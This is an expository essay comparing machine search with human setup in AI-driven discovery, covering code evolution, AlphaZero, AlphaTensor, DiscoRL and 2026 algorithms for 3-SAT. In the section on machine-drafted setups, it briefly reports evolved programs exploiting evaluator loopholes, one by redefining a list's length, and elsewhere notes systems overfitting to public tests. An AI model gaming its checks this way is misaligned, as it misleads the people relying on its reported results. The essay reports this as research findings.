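| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8795 | 0.8739 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Circle packing ↑ | 2.63590 | 2.632 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap ↓ | 0.3812 | 0.3811 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems (the first six rows), and random sampling did so on four. The simple methods also took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve. Each program could run for up to five minutes and could contain its own numerical optimizer, so much of the searching probably happened inside the programs. That would explain why the loop's method of choosing among them mattered so little.

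Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so one lucky or unlucky run could change the count. Several of the differences are also tiny. But the team adjusted the system's settings to improve its results, and ShinkaEvolve's lead developer helped with the runs, so poor handling probably doesn't explain the result.

They found similar results in three other areas. With 50 programs each, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten tasks that ask for heuristics for hard optimization problems. In machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such contests, on six of ten. The third area was designing chains of model calls to answer competition mathematics questions. The chains from ShinkaEvolve, random sampling and another automated method all did worse on new questions than asking the model several times and taking the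 most common answer. Because the evaluator was noisy, the searches had picked chains that scored well by luck on the questions used for selection.

### Changing the prompt and the formulation

Gideoni and colleagues then kept ShinkaEvolve the same and changed its prompt. The circle-packing problem asks for 26 circles inside a unit square, with the sum of their radii as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt states the best known result, suggests placing circles at the corners and larger ones in the middle, and names optimization software to use. With this prompt, all three runs found the record packing that Lange and colleagues had reported. With a plain prompt, one of three runs did. With only six runs, the difference could be due to chance. If the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three runs with the default prompt would succeed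 one time in five.

Both simple methods also did worse with the expert prompt than with the plain one. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the expert prompt's advice addresses mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make. If so, part of ShinkaEvolve's apparent strength as a search method comes from advice that people wrote after watching it fail.

Their other experiment changed the problem's formulation. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each of the two has a distance from zero beyond which it is never negative. The product of these distances cannot fall below a certain constant, and nobody knows its exact value. Any suitable function gives an upper limit on the constant, so the goal is to find a function with a small product.

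Someone has to choose the family of functions before the search starts. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 with a family with three adjustable numbers, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved this to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed seven adjustable numbers and rescaled the formulas to avoid numerical errors. All three methods they ran reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Changing the formulation improved the result roughly 20 times as much as searching within the old one had.

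Other families go much further, as Georgiev and colleagues show.

| Family of functions | Best result by people | Best result by machine search |
|---|---|---|
| Hermite polynomials, three adjustable numbers | 0.3523 | 0.3521 |
| Hermite polynomials, seven adjustable numbers | none reported | 0.3482 |
| Laguerre polynomials with chosen roots | 0.3283 | 0.3216 |
| A different construction, not yet published | 0.3102 | none reported |

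In the third row, AlphaEvolve made a substantial improvement within a family of functions that people had chosen. But mathematicians got the best result with a different kind of function. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that AlphaEvolve would need a different setup to find it. In this problem, the choice of family limits how good the result can be, and the search gets close to that limit.

### Where a bigger search seems to matter

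The strongest evidence for AlphaEvolve in the comparison is its result on the kissing number, the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping (12 in three dimensions). In 11 dimensions, people had found an arrangement of 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one of 593. Both simple methods stopped at 438 and ShinkaEvolve at 402, so something in AlphaEvolve's run produced a far better result than $20 of sampling did.

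The gap could come from AlphaEvolve's budget, the way the problem was framed or the search loop. Google DeepMind has not published the budget for the problem, but Gideoni and colleagues think it was probably much larger than theirs and that the prompt contained more expert knowledge. Bäuerle and colleagues say specialists learned to frame kissing problems as a timed search that improves the starting points and the search program together. Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service, according to Tamulevičius, a Google engineer. Outsiders could compare it with sequential sampling by giving both the same plain prompt and known budget.

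The second autocorrelation inequality is better evidence that searching longer helps. AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962 in a quick experiment, and two mathematicians then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly move a solution in the direction that improves it fastest. When Georgiev's team ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also found, after a few hours, that gradient-based methods worked, and it eventually reached 0.961. Its solution was a function with 50,000 steps, so a larger search space may also have contributed.

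The design of the loop may also matter. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets. These comparisons are between elaborate systems, so they do not show that any of them would beat sequential sampling.

Simpler loops have also set records. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that broke ten records for $28. It makes one model call per round and keeps no database of programs. People supplied a checker and a competent starting program that already optimized the circles' positions and computed the best radii exactly. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, used no loop. They mostly asked each model once per problem, on 103 unsolved problems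 with automatic checkers, and the models produced six new results. These models were newer than Gemini 2.5 and reasoned at length before answering, so some of the search took place inside the model.

### What the later rounds add

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four code-evolution systems, with 100 rounds in each run. The most common edits adjusted numbers in the code. Edits that changed the algorithm's structure, made it faster or brought in an outside library were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier.

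To measure how much of the improvement came from tuning alone, researchers took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems. A language model marked the adjustable numbers in each program, and a standard optimization method then tested 24 settings of those numbers. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. In the most extreme case, 100 rounds of evolution reached a score of 0.521 on a geometry problem, while tuning a program from partway through that run reached 0.886.

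So a numerical tool that needs little compute could have replaced much of the later search. That leaves the early rounds, when a program gets its basic structure. Pelleriti and colleagues gave a model the same prompts that had led to 36 record-setting programs, ten times each. It almost never reproduced the original program, but the new programs typically scored about three quarters as high as the originals. Much of the gain was therefore available to anyone with the same model and prompt.

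### Starting programs and hints in systems research

The human setup may account for more of the gains on mathematical problems with a few adjustable numbers. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA on ten problems from computer systems research, where each candidate is a scheduling or routing algorithm, usually scored by a simulator. They found cases in which the quality of the setup changed the outcome.

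One task was to reorder a table so that a language model processing its rows could reuse more of its earlier work. The search stalled when it started from a program that never reordered columns, but starting from the best published algorithm led it to one that was three times faster. The combined score never rose above 0.74 when that published algorithm was the only starting point, and reached 0.7755 when the search started from several programs of different designs. On another task, scheduling jobs on cheap cloud computers that can be taken away without warning, a simple starting program led to better results than the best published one, which kept the search close to its own approach.

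Hints also had mixed effects. A search for a way to share work among processors stopped improving after 12 rounds. The researchers then suggested allocating in proportion to demand, and the score rose by 28%. In a data-transfer problem, suggesting that all destinations share one tree of routes raised the score by 48%. But a hint to process database transactions in batches led the search to poor designs, and without the hint it found a policy that was 30% faster.

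In the first of these hints, a person suggested proportional allocation, and the model then arrived at Hamilton's method, an old rule for dividing seats in the US Congress among the states. Cheng and colleagues present the resulting algorithm as an example of a machine borrowing from a distant field. The model did have to connect proportional allocation to Hamilton's method, but the hint made that connection much easier.

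### Machines that draft the setup

A system that writes its own setup would weaken the case for crediting people with the gains. Several systems now do part of this work. Bäuerle and colleagues built an assistant for AlphaEvolve that takes a short description of a problem and writes the problem statement, the starting program and the evaluator. Eleven mathematicians used it for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments. One said they would never really have gotten anywhere writing the code without help.

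The assistant's drafts were often wrong or incomplete, and the mathematicians expected to revise them. In one exchange, a mathematician was looking for a small set of planes that met a condition, but the search was stuck because the score changed only when a whole plane became unnecessary. The mathematician and a member of the AlphaEvolve team worked out a score that gave partial credit. A second program checked each setup for loopholes that the team had seen before, but new ones still appeared. One evolved program redefined the length of a list.

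The mathematicians searched over setups themselves, running about 200 experiments per person and using AlphaEvolve's results to decide what to try next. A paper that reports only the last setup leaves that work out. The assistant also relies on human experience, because its instructions contain what the team had learned about framing problems for AlphaEvolve.

*Janus* (2026) describes a system that automates more of the evaluation. It is for problems in which a real test is impractical to run often, so a language model writes fast programs that predict the result. The system adjusts the numbers in these programs to fit the real test results so far, and keeps the programs that predict them well. It therefore designs the evaluator it routinely uses, but people still decide what the real test measures. Even this much automation is unusual. *EvoMaestro* (October 2026) describes the loop that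 existing systems share, in which the user provides the evaluation function.

Machines have also helped choose the problems. Wang and Motwani's team had coding agents search the literature for suitable unsolved problems, and human experts then narrowed the list. None of these systems has yet been shown to notice that a family of functions is too small and replace it with a better one, as Gideoni and colleagues did with the uncertainty inequality.

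### An experiment that would divide the credit

Most of these studies change one thing at a time. To divide the credit, researchers would have to vary the setup and the search together, because a good search may be worth more with a good setup. The simplest version has four conditions. Suppose that a method's average score, out of 100, came out like this:

| | Sequential sampling | Full pipeline |
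|---|---|---|
| Plain setup | 60 | 65 |
| Expert setup | 80 | 95 |

The expert setup adds 20 points with the crude search and 30 with the full pipeline, an average of 25. Replacing the crude search with the full pipeline adds 5 points with the plain setup and 15 with the expert one, an average of 10. Averaging would therefore credit 25 points of the 35-point total gain to the setup and 10 to the pipeline. This is a convention, but it treats both contributions alike, and the shares add up to the whole gain.

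On the uncertainty inequality, all three methods reached 0.3482 with the new formulation, but even the simplest used a language model. Gideoni and colleagues did not report what an ordinary numerical optimizer would find with the same seven adjustable numbers. If it also reached 0.3482, the language model would not have been needed for that result.

A full experiment would therefore use one language model throughout and cross four kinds of search with three kinds of setup. The searches would be an ordinary optimizer, random sampling, sequential sampling and a full pipeline, each with the same total budget and at least ten runs per problem. The optimizer would tune the numbers in the starting program. The setups would be:

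- A plain one, with a naive starting program and a prompt that only states the problem.
- One that experts write, with a record of their hours and of every version they tried.
- One that a language model writes from the same plain statement, with no human corrections. Its trial runs would count towards the budget.

The setups could differ in the family of candidates, the starting program, the hints and the score that guides the search. The same separate evaluator, hidden from the search, would judge the final results of every setup. Pelleriti and colleagues showed why this is necessary when they rescored programs on hidden tests for competitive programming problems. Two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of the problems. The researchers would also have to choose problems whose best formulation people found after the model's training cutoff, because otherwise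 the model might remember it.

If the machine-written setups did as well as the expert ones across many such problems, the argument that people do the inventing would be much weaker. If they did no better than the plain ones, code evolution would look more like a powerful tool for searching spaces that people design. Researchers could then change one part of the expert setup at a time to find out whether the machine lacked a good hint, score or family of candidates.

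## Strategies and algorithms learned without human examples

Even careful comparisons of setups and searches can't rule out that code evolution draws on human ideas, because the language model that writes the programs was trained on what people wrote about similar problems. A program that learns only by playing against itself, or only from a score, has no human text or games to recombine. If it finds a good strategy that people lack, the strategy must have come from its own experience. People still choose the game, the reward and the network design, so these programs can show that machines don't always need human ideas, but not that they can do without problems set by people.

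### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that looks ahead through the suggested moves. Its designers gave it the rules of chess but no human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be read accurately from the trained network's internal numbers, so AlphaZero had rediscovered them by playing. This also matters for language models, because it shows that a machine can reach a published idea without having read it.

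Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that each one corresponds to a direction in the network's internal numbers. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect positions from AlphaZero's games where two late versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, prefer different moves. The ideas behind these moves are likely to be ones that AlphaZero learned late.
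2. For each position, compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with worse lines that its search also considered. Find a set of weights that scores the preferred line higher at every move, using as few of the internal numbers as possible.
3. Keep the concept only if it can be taught to a weaker version of AlphaZero.
4. Keep it only if AlphaZero's games express it better than human games do.

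For the second step, suppose the network described each position with three numbers. The preferred line leads to 2, 5, 1 and the rejected line to 2, 3, 1. The weights 0, 1, 0 give the preferred line a score of 5 and the rejected line a score of 3, so the second number seems to track whatever AlphaZero was aiming for. In the real network, one of the layers the team studied has 16,384 numbers, and the weights must satisfy many such comparisons at once. The method can also run in reverse to find things AlphaZero was trying to avoid.

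In the third step, the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The fourth step removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 in every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and checked which set let them reconstruct the concept more accurately. A concept passed if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This is a fairly weak test of novelty, since human games may express a concept quite well and still give a slightly larger error. It also doesn't identify ideas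 that players have written about but seldom use.

### What four grandmasters learned

The team then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The team did not tell them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

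| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, where Black would chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so White could give up its queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster's score on puzzles about this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

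Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. Schut and colleagues say that players know the elements of this concept from other settings, but that the combination here was new and surprising. If they are right, a program that had never seen a human game combined ideas people already had in a new way, so recombination is not just a side effect of learning from human text.

The teaching results are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that it may have primed the players to look for strange moves. The experiment with weaker versions of AlphaZero had a control group that studied random positions, but the experiment with grandmasters did not. A future study could add a second group of players who study AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles that have no concept in common. If that group improved as much, the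 grandmasters probably learned AlphaZero's general style of play rather than the particular concepts.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo had trained on human games before playing against itself, but in 2017 DeepMind built a stronger version that learned from self-play alone, and other superhuman programs followed.

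Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, up to the 60th move of each game, to see how human play changed. They measured the quality of each move by comparing it with the move that KataGo, a superhuman program, rated best in that position. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's move 52%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

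A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the record. A game that first differed at move 10 scored 50, and one that first differed at move 6 scored 54. The score tends to fall over the years because, as the record grows, new games match earlier ones for longer. A terrible move can also be novel, so the novelty score means little without the quality score.

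Move quality had been fairly flat for 66 years and rose sharply after 2016. Novelty also jumped. Before the superhuman programs arrived, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse. Novel moves had improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6.

Perhaps players had simply memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

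- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves improved in a similar way.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games have left the record, so players can hardly have memorised the right answers. These moves improved too.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. These also improved.
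- They added 600,000 moves from computer games to the record, dated just before the superhuman programs appeared. The jump in novelty hardly changed.

So players seem to have learned something general enough to use in positions they had never seen. They may have absorbed new heuristics from the programs. But a program that only showed players how many points each of their moves had lost would also improve their play, without teaching them any strategy of its own. Separating these explanations would require identifying the players' new habits and checking whether they came from the programs' games. Shin and colleagues leave open how the new moves differed in kind from the old ones.

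### Matrix multiplication as a game

A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The method taught in school multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven. The entries of a matrix can themselves be matrices, so his method can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices, and the reduction grows with size. With two rounds of the method, multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 49 multiplications instead of 64.

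Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for matrix multiplication methods into a single-player game. Their program AlphaTensor, based on AlphaZero, starts with a three-dimensional grid of zeros and ones that records which products go into which entry of the answer. For 2 × 2 matrices, the grid has 64 cells, eight of which contain a one. Each move specifies one multiplication and subtracts its effect from the grid, and the aim is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. Clearing the ones separately takes eight moves. Strassen's method takes seven, because each move changes several cells at once and later moves cancel the errors left by earlier ones.

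The player loses one point per move, so the highest-scoring game gives the algorithm with the fewest multiplications. A finished game is also a proof that the algorithm is correct. The game is difficult because each move has more than a trillion options for most interesting sizes.

AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's algorithm and other known ones, and improved on the best known algorithms for several matrix sizes. Its most famous result is an algorithm that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Applying this algorithm recursively five times to multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. AlphaTensor also found more than 14,000 nonequivalent ways to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications in ordinary arithmetic, when people had previously known one.

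Each of these solutions fits only one size of matrix, but in one case people generalized such solutions. AlphaTensor found algorithms for multiplying a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. The researchers noticed a pattern in its algorithms for sizes 3 to 6, extended it to every size n and proved that it works. The general algorithm needs (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, which is 54 when n is 10. Earlier methods needed roughly n², or about 100.

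### A random walk that matched AlphaTensor

Within days of the AlphaTensor paper, two mathematicians announced a better result for 5 × 5 matrices. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, explain how they found it. They start with a correct algorithm, usually the school method, and change it at random in ways that keep it correct. In their notation an algorithm is a sum of terms with three factors, and each term costs one multiplication. When two terms share a factor, one can rewrite them as two different terms:

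a·b·c + a·b′·c′ = a·(b + b′)·c + a·b′·(c′ − c)

Kauers and Moosbauer call this a flip. A flip alone does not reduce the number of multiplications, but after enough flips two terms may share two factors. Those terms then merge into one, as a·b·c + a·b·c′ becomes a·b·(c + c′), which removes one multiplication. For 2 × 2 matrices, Strassen's algorithm is eight steps from the school method. For 3 × 3 matrices, more than 95% of random walks of up to ten million steps reached 23 multiplications, which matches a record from 1976.

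For larger matrices, they kept a pool of 20,000 algorithms at each level and started new walks from them. The table gives the number of multiplications for the sizes where the methods differ most.

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Best before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | Modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 | Ordinary | 64 | 63 | 62 |
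| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | Ordinary | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | Ordinary | 98 | 98 | 97 |

Starting from the school method, the walks got no lower than 97 multiplications. Kauers and Moosbauer reached 95 by starting instead from AlphaTensor's algorithm, which uses 96, and the search took only seconds.

Mossel cites this work as showing that "standard combinatorial search methods" could find some of AlphaTensor's algorithms. Mossel is right about the results, since random flips reached 47 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices without any help from AlphaTensor. But the method wasn't standard, because Kauers and Moosbauer introduced it as new. The comparison shows that a well-chosen way of making small changes can replace a large trained network, much as Lenat and Haase would have predicted. It doesn't show that what AlphaTensor did was trivial.

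The flip is also a better example of a new heuristic than anything AlphaTensor produced, because it fits on one line and other people have used it. According to *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂* (2026), researchers have since applied flip graphs to matrices with special structure, added moves between different sizes, run the search on graphics processors, and improved the 5 × 5 record several more times. AlphaTensor must have had tactics for choosing its moves too, because training it on many sizes together improved its results. But those tactics are in the network's weights, and other people could reuse mainly the algorithms in the paper.

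### A learning rule found by machine

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. An update rule specifies how to adjust the agent's network after each batch of experience. People have developed these rules over decades, and most use a value function, the agent's prediction of how much reward it will collect from its current situation. An update rule guides learning without guaranteeing success, so it is a heuristic, and a very general one.

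*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) showed that a machine could learn a rule for reinforcement learning, including its own alternative to the value function. Although the rule was learned only on toy problems, agents trained with it played Atari video games at a non-trivial level.

A larger version, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025 (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). It searches for a second neural network, the meta-network, which takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and defines the loss, the quantity the agent adjusts itself to reduce. In a hand-made rule, a person writes the loss as an equation. Agents also make extra predictions to which nobody has assigned a meaning, so the meta-network can give them one.

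The meta-network starts with random weights and is useless at first. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns by following it. The researchers measure how well the agents do, calculate how to change the meta-network so that they would do better, and repeat the cycle. *GREMLIN* (2026), a later project with a much smaller budget, reports that the best rule from the first run took about 600 million steps in each of 57 Atari games, or 34.2 billion in all.

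That rule, Disco57, beat earlier hand-designed rules on the Atari games, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). Since the search had used the same games, the result could have been overfitting. Testing the finished rule with new agents in environments the search had not used is a better check. The team tried Disco57 on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then added both sets to the search, which produced a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

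Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat the state of the art or came close on several of these benchmarks, and that it improved as they added environments. It also worked for agents with much larger networks than those in the search. It transferred far better than the packing rule c14, probably in part because its training was broader. FunSearch scored c14 on only five lists.

Disco103's successes, however, were in settings where agents learn alone. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) points out that when two agents learn to cooperate, every change in one alters the situation the other is learning from. A rule trained only on solitary agents was not trained to account for this.

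### What people supplied

AlphaZero, AlphaTensor and DiscoRL learned without human examples, but people made many choices before the learning began. Chess and Go come with exact rules and a clear winner, so nobody had to design an evaluator. For AlphaTensor, Fawzi and colleagues had to turn matrix multiplication into a game, drawing on a mathematical description that researchers had used since Strassen. They also limited the numbers a move could contain, typically to between −2 and 2, and acknowledge that this might rule out better algorithms.

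AlphaTensor's developers also gave it five million practice puzzles and a network designed for three-dimensional grids. The puzzles are hard to solve, but the developers could make them easily by choosing moves at random and adding up their effects. Training on both the puzzles and the real problem worked substantially better than training on either alone. The puzzles contain no human algorithm, but AlphaTensor still benefited from a human heuristic, working backwards from a solution.

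In DiscoRL, researchers chose the games, the measure of success, and the form of the update rule, which was a network that took in predictions and rewards and output a loss. Within those limits the system had more freedom than FunSearch, because the meta-network could give the extra predictions any meaning that helped. The researchers found that some of these predictions track upcoming large rewards and how uncertain the agent's future choices will be.

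### Strategies that nobody can write down

Herrmann and Pallez wanted ideas that could be stated apart from their code, and most of the strategies in this section can't be. Schut and colleagues' method produces example positions without a written description, and they admit that it may be unclear what the examples of one concept have in common. Further analysis may not help much. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but only 50–65% from the deeper layers, which matter most for its strength.

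A strategy can be a heuristic even if no one can state it. Grandmasters can't fully explain their own judgement, and they learn much of it from examples, as the four champions did from AlphaZero's. But an unstated strategy is hard to reuse, and hard to check against prior art because there is no written description to search for. People can apply the flip to a new problem by reading one equation, while a player who wants to use AlphaZero's strategy in a different game has to train a new network.

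Google DeepMind has released the code for DiscoRL and the weights of Disco103, the update rule it learned, so researchers could test how much of the learned strategy can be put into words. They could write an ordinary update rule that also predicts large rewards and future indecision, and run it on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. If the handwritten rule kept most of Disco103's advantage, the machine would have found a heuristic that people can state, and researchers could search the literature for it. If the advantage disappeared, whatever makes Disco103 good would still be somewhere in its weights.

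## The algorithms and proofs of 2026: new methods or new combinations

Nobody can search the literature for a strategy that exists only in a network's weights, but language models write out their results, so specialists can read them, restate them and look for earlier versions of the same ideas. In 2026, models solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics and computer science. Most of the solutions are proofs, each of which settles one question. A few are algorithms, which are closer to heuristics because people can apply them to new cases. Algorithms guarantee a correct answer, so they aren't heuristics in the strict sense, but the idea behind one can guide the search for others.

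### Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n on/off switches can be set to obey every rule in a list, where each rule involves at most three switches. A typical rule requires at least one of three things: switch 4 is on, switch 7 is off or switch 9 is on. Trying all the settings takes up to 2^n attempts, which is about 10^30 for 100 switches. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method takes time that grows exponentially, at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. This is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and hundreds of later results assumed it.

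On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published algorithms that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with proofs checked in Lean. The algorithms also count the variable settings that satisfy a formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input and wrote 14 million tokens doing so. OpenAI's paper is dated 17 October.

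In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's running time. Leaving out minor factors, it is 2 raised to the power

C × n × log log n / √(log n)

for some constant C. As n grows, this exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, so it eventually drops below cn for any c.

### Reading the count off a curve

OpenAI's paper contains two algorithms. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the slightly slower one in plain terms.

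The obvious way to save work is to split the puzzle. If 100 switches formed two groups of 50 and no rule connected the groups, a program could count the good settings of each group and multiply. That means trying 2 × 2^50 settings instead of 2^100. Hard puzzles don't split like this, because their rules tie every part to every other part. OpenAI's algorithm instead builds a family of related puzzles, some of which do split:

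1. Give each rule a score, 1 if a setting obeys it and 0 if not. Multiply the scores for each setting and add up the products over all settings. The total is the number of good settings.
2. Add a dial, T. Each rule now reads a blend of switches that depends on T. At T = 0 every blend is the original switch, so the total is the true count.
3. Find other dial positions where the rules fall into separate groups of switches. A few links between groups always remain, and the algorithm replaces these with summaries, such as how many switches in another group are on. It then goes through every combination of summary values.
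4. Compute the total at each of these positions, along with how fast it is changing.
5. The total is a polynomial in T, so enough values and rates of change fix the whole curve. Read off its value at T = 0.

Dias and Lima give a small example with three switches. The first rule requires at least one of switches 1 and 2 to be on, and the second requires the same of switches 2 and 3. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Replacing switch 2 in the second rule with (1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3 makes the total 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the two rules share no switches and can be counted separately. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, which gives a total of 3 × 1 = 3. The total falls by 2 for each unit of T, so going back to T = 0 gives 5, the correct count.

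Finding that slope takes the most computation. At T = 1, the second rule's score changes at a rate of 0 if switch 3 is on, and at minus the value of switch 2 if switch 3 is off. The slope is therefore minus the number of good settings of switches 1 and 2 in which switch 2 is on, which is −2. To compute it, we had to bring switch 2 back into a rule that no longer included it. That is easy here, but a large puzzle needs many higher rates of change, and each one brings back more links at once.

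The algorithm therefore has to balance three kinds of work. Larger groups take longer to count, smaller groups need more summaries, and using fewer dial positions means computing more rates of change. OpenAI's construction keeps all three well below 2^n by using about √(log n)/(log log n)² groups. That number grows so slowly that the formula gives only about seven groups for a puzzle whose number of switches is a million digits long.

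OpenAI's second algorithm, which combines small tables of numbers along a network, takes time 2^(Cn/√(ln n)) on puzzles with n switches and few rules per switch. This is less than 2^n only when n is greater than e^(C²), which is about 8,100 switches if C = 3 and about 10^43 if C = 10. Dias and Lima traced the constant through the proof for a standard family of hard random puzzles and got roughly 600,000. At that value, n has to be so large that writing it down would take more than 500 billion binary digits, so the algorithm is useless in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) reduces the sizes at which Anthropic's version starts to win.

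### How new the 3-SAT idea is

Most of the algorithm's parts are old. Dias and Lima trace counting with polynomials to Leslie Valiant's work in the 1970s. The step that turns an arbitrary puzzle into puzzles with few rules per switch is also decades older than the algorithm, as are the error-correcting codes in its sharper version. Dias and Lima name no earlier use of the dial on a satisfiability puzzle, but their paper is about the method's limits, not its history.

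The dial resembles an earlier method, however. In 1991 Richard Lipton showed that the permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of numbers, is as hard to calculate for typical grids as for the worst ones. He shifted a given grid along a line, took the permanent at several other points on the line and used those values to recover the permanent of the original grid. Lipton's points are random, whereas OpenAI's algorithm uses positions where the puzzle falls apart. The main new contribution seems to be designing a family with enough such positions and a curve simple enough to reconstruct.

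The idea can be stated in one sentence: put the hard problem in a family with easy members, solve those, and interpolate back. The if-part that Lenat required is also clear. The answer must vary as a polynomial of fairly low degree, and there must be enough easy members. That makes the idea a better candidate for a new heuristic than the packing rule c12, even though c12 is the one that works on real lists.

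Gowers's measure of difficulty gives a rough estimate of how much Anthropic's model searched. If each distinct attempt took about 1,000 tokens, 14 million tokens would cover about 14,000 attempts, enough to try every combination of about 14 yes-or-no hints. So either the algorithm needed few hints beyond what the model already knew, or the model chose its attempts much better than chance. Anthropic's account omits the number of other runs that failed, and a thousand failures would add about ten more hints.

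Two companies' models also reached the same result a day apart. When people make the same discovery at about the same time, it is often because the necessary ideas are already published. That is probably true here too, since both models were presumably trained on much the same literature. But complexity theorists had access to the same papers, and the hypothesis had still stood for 27 years.

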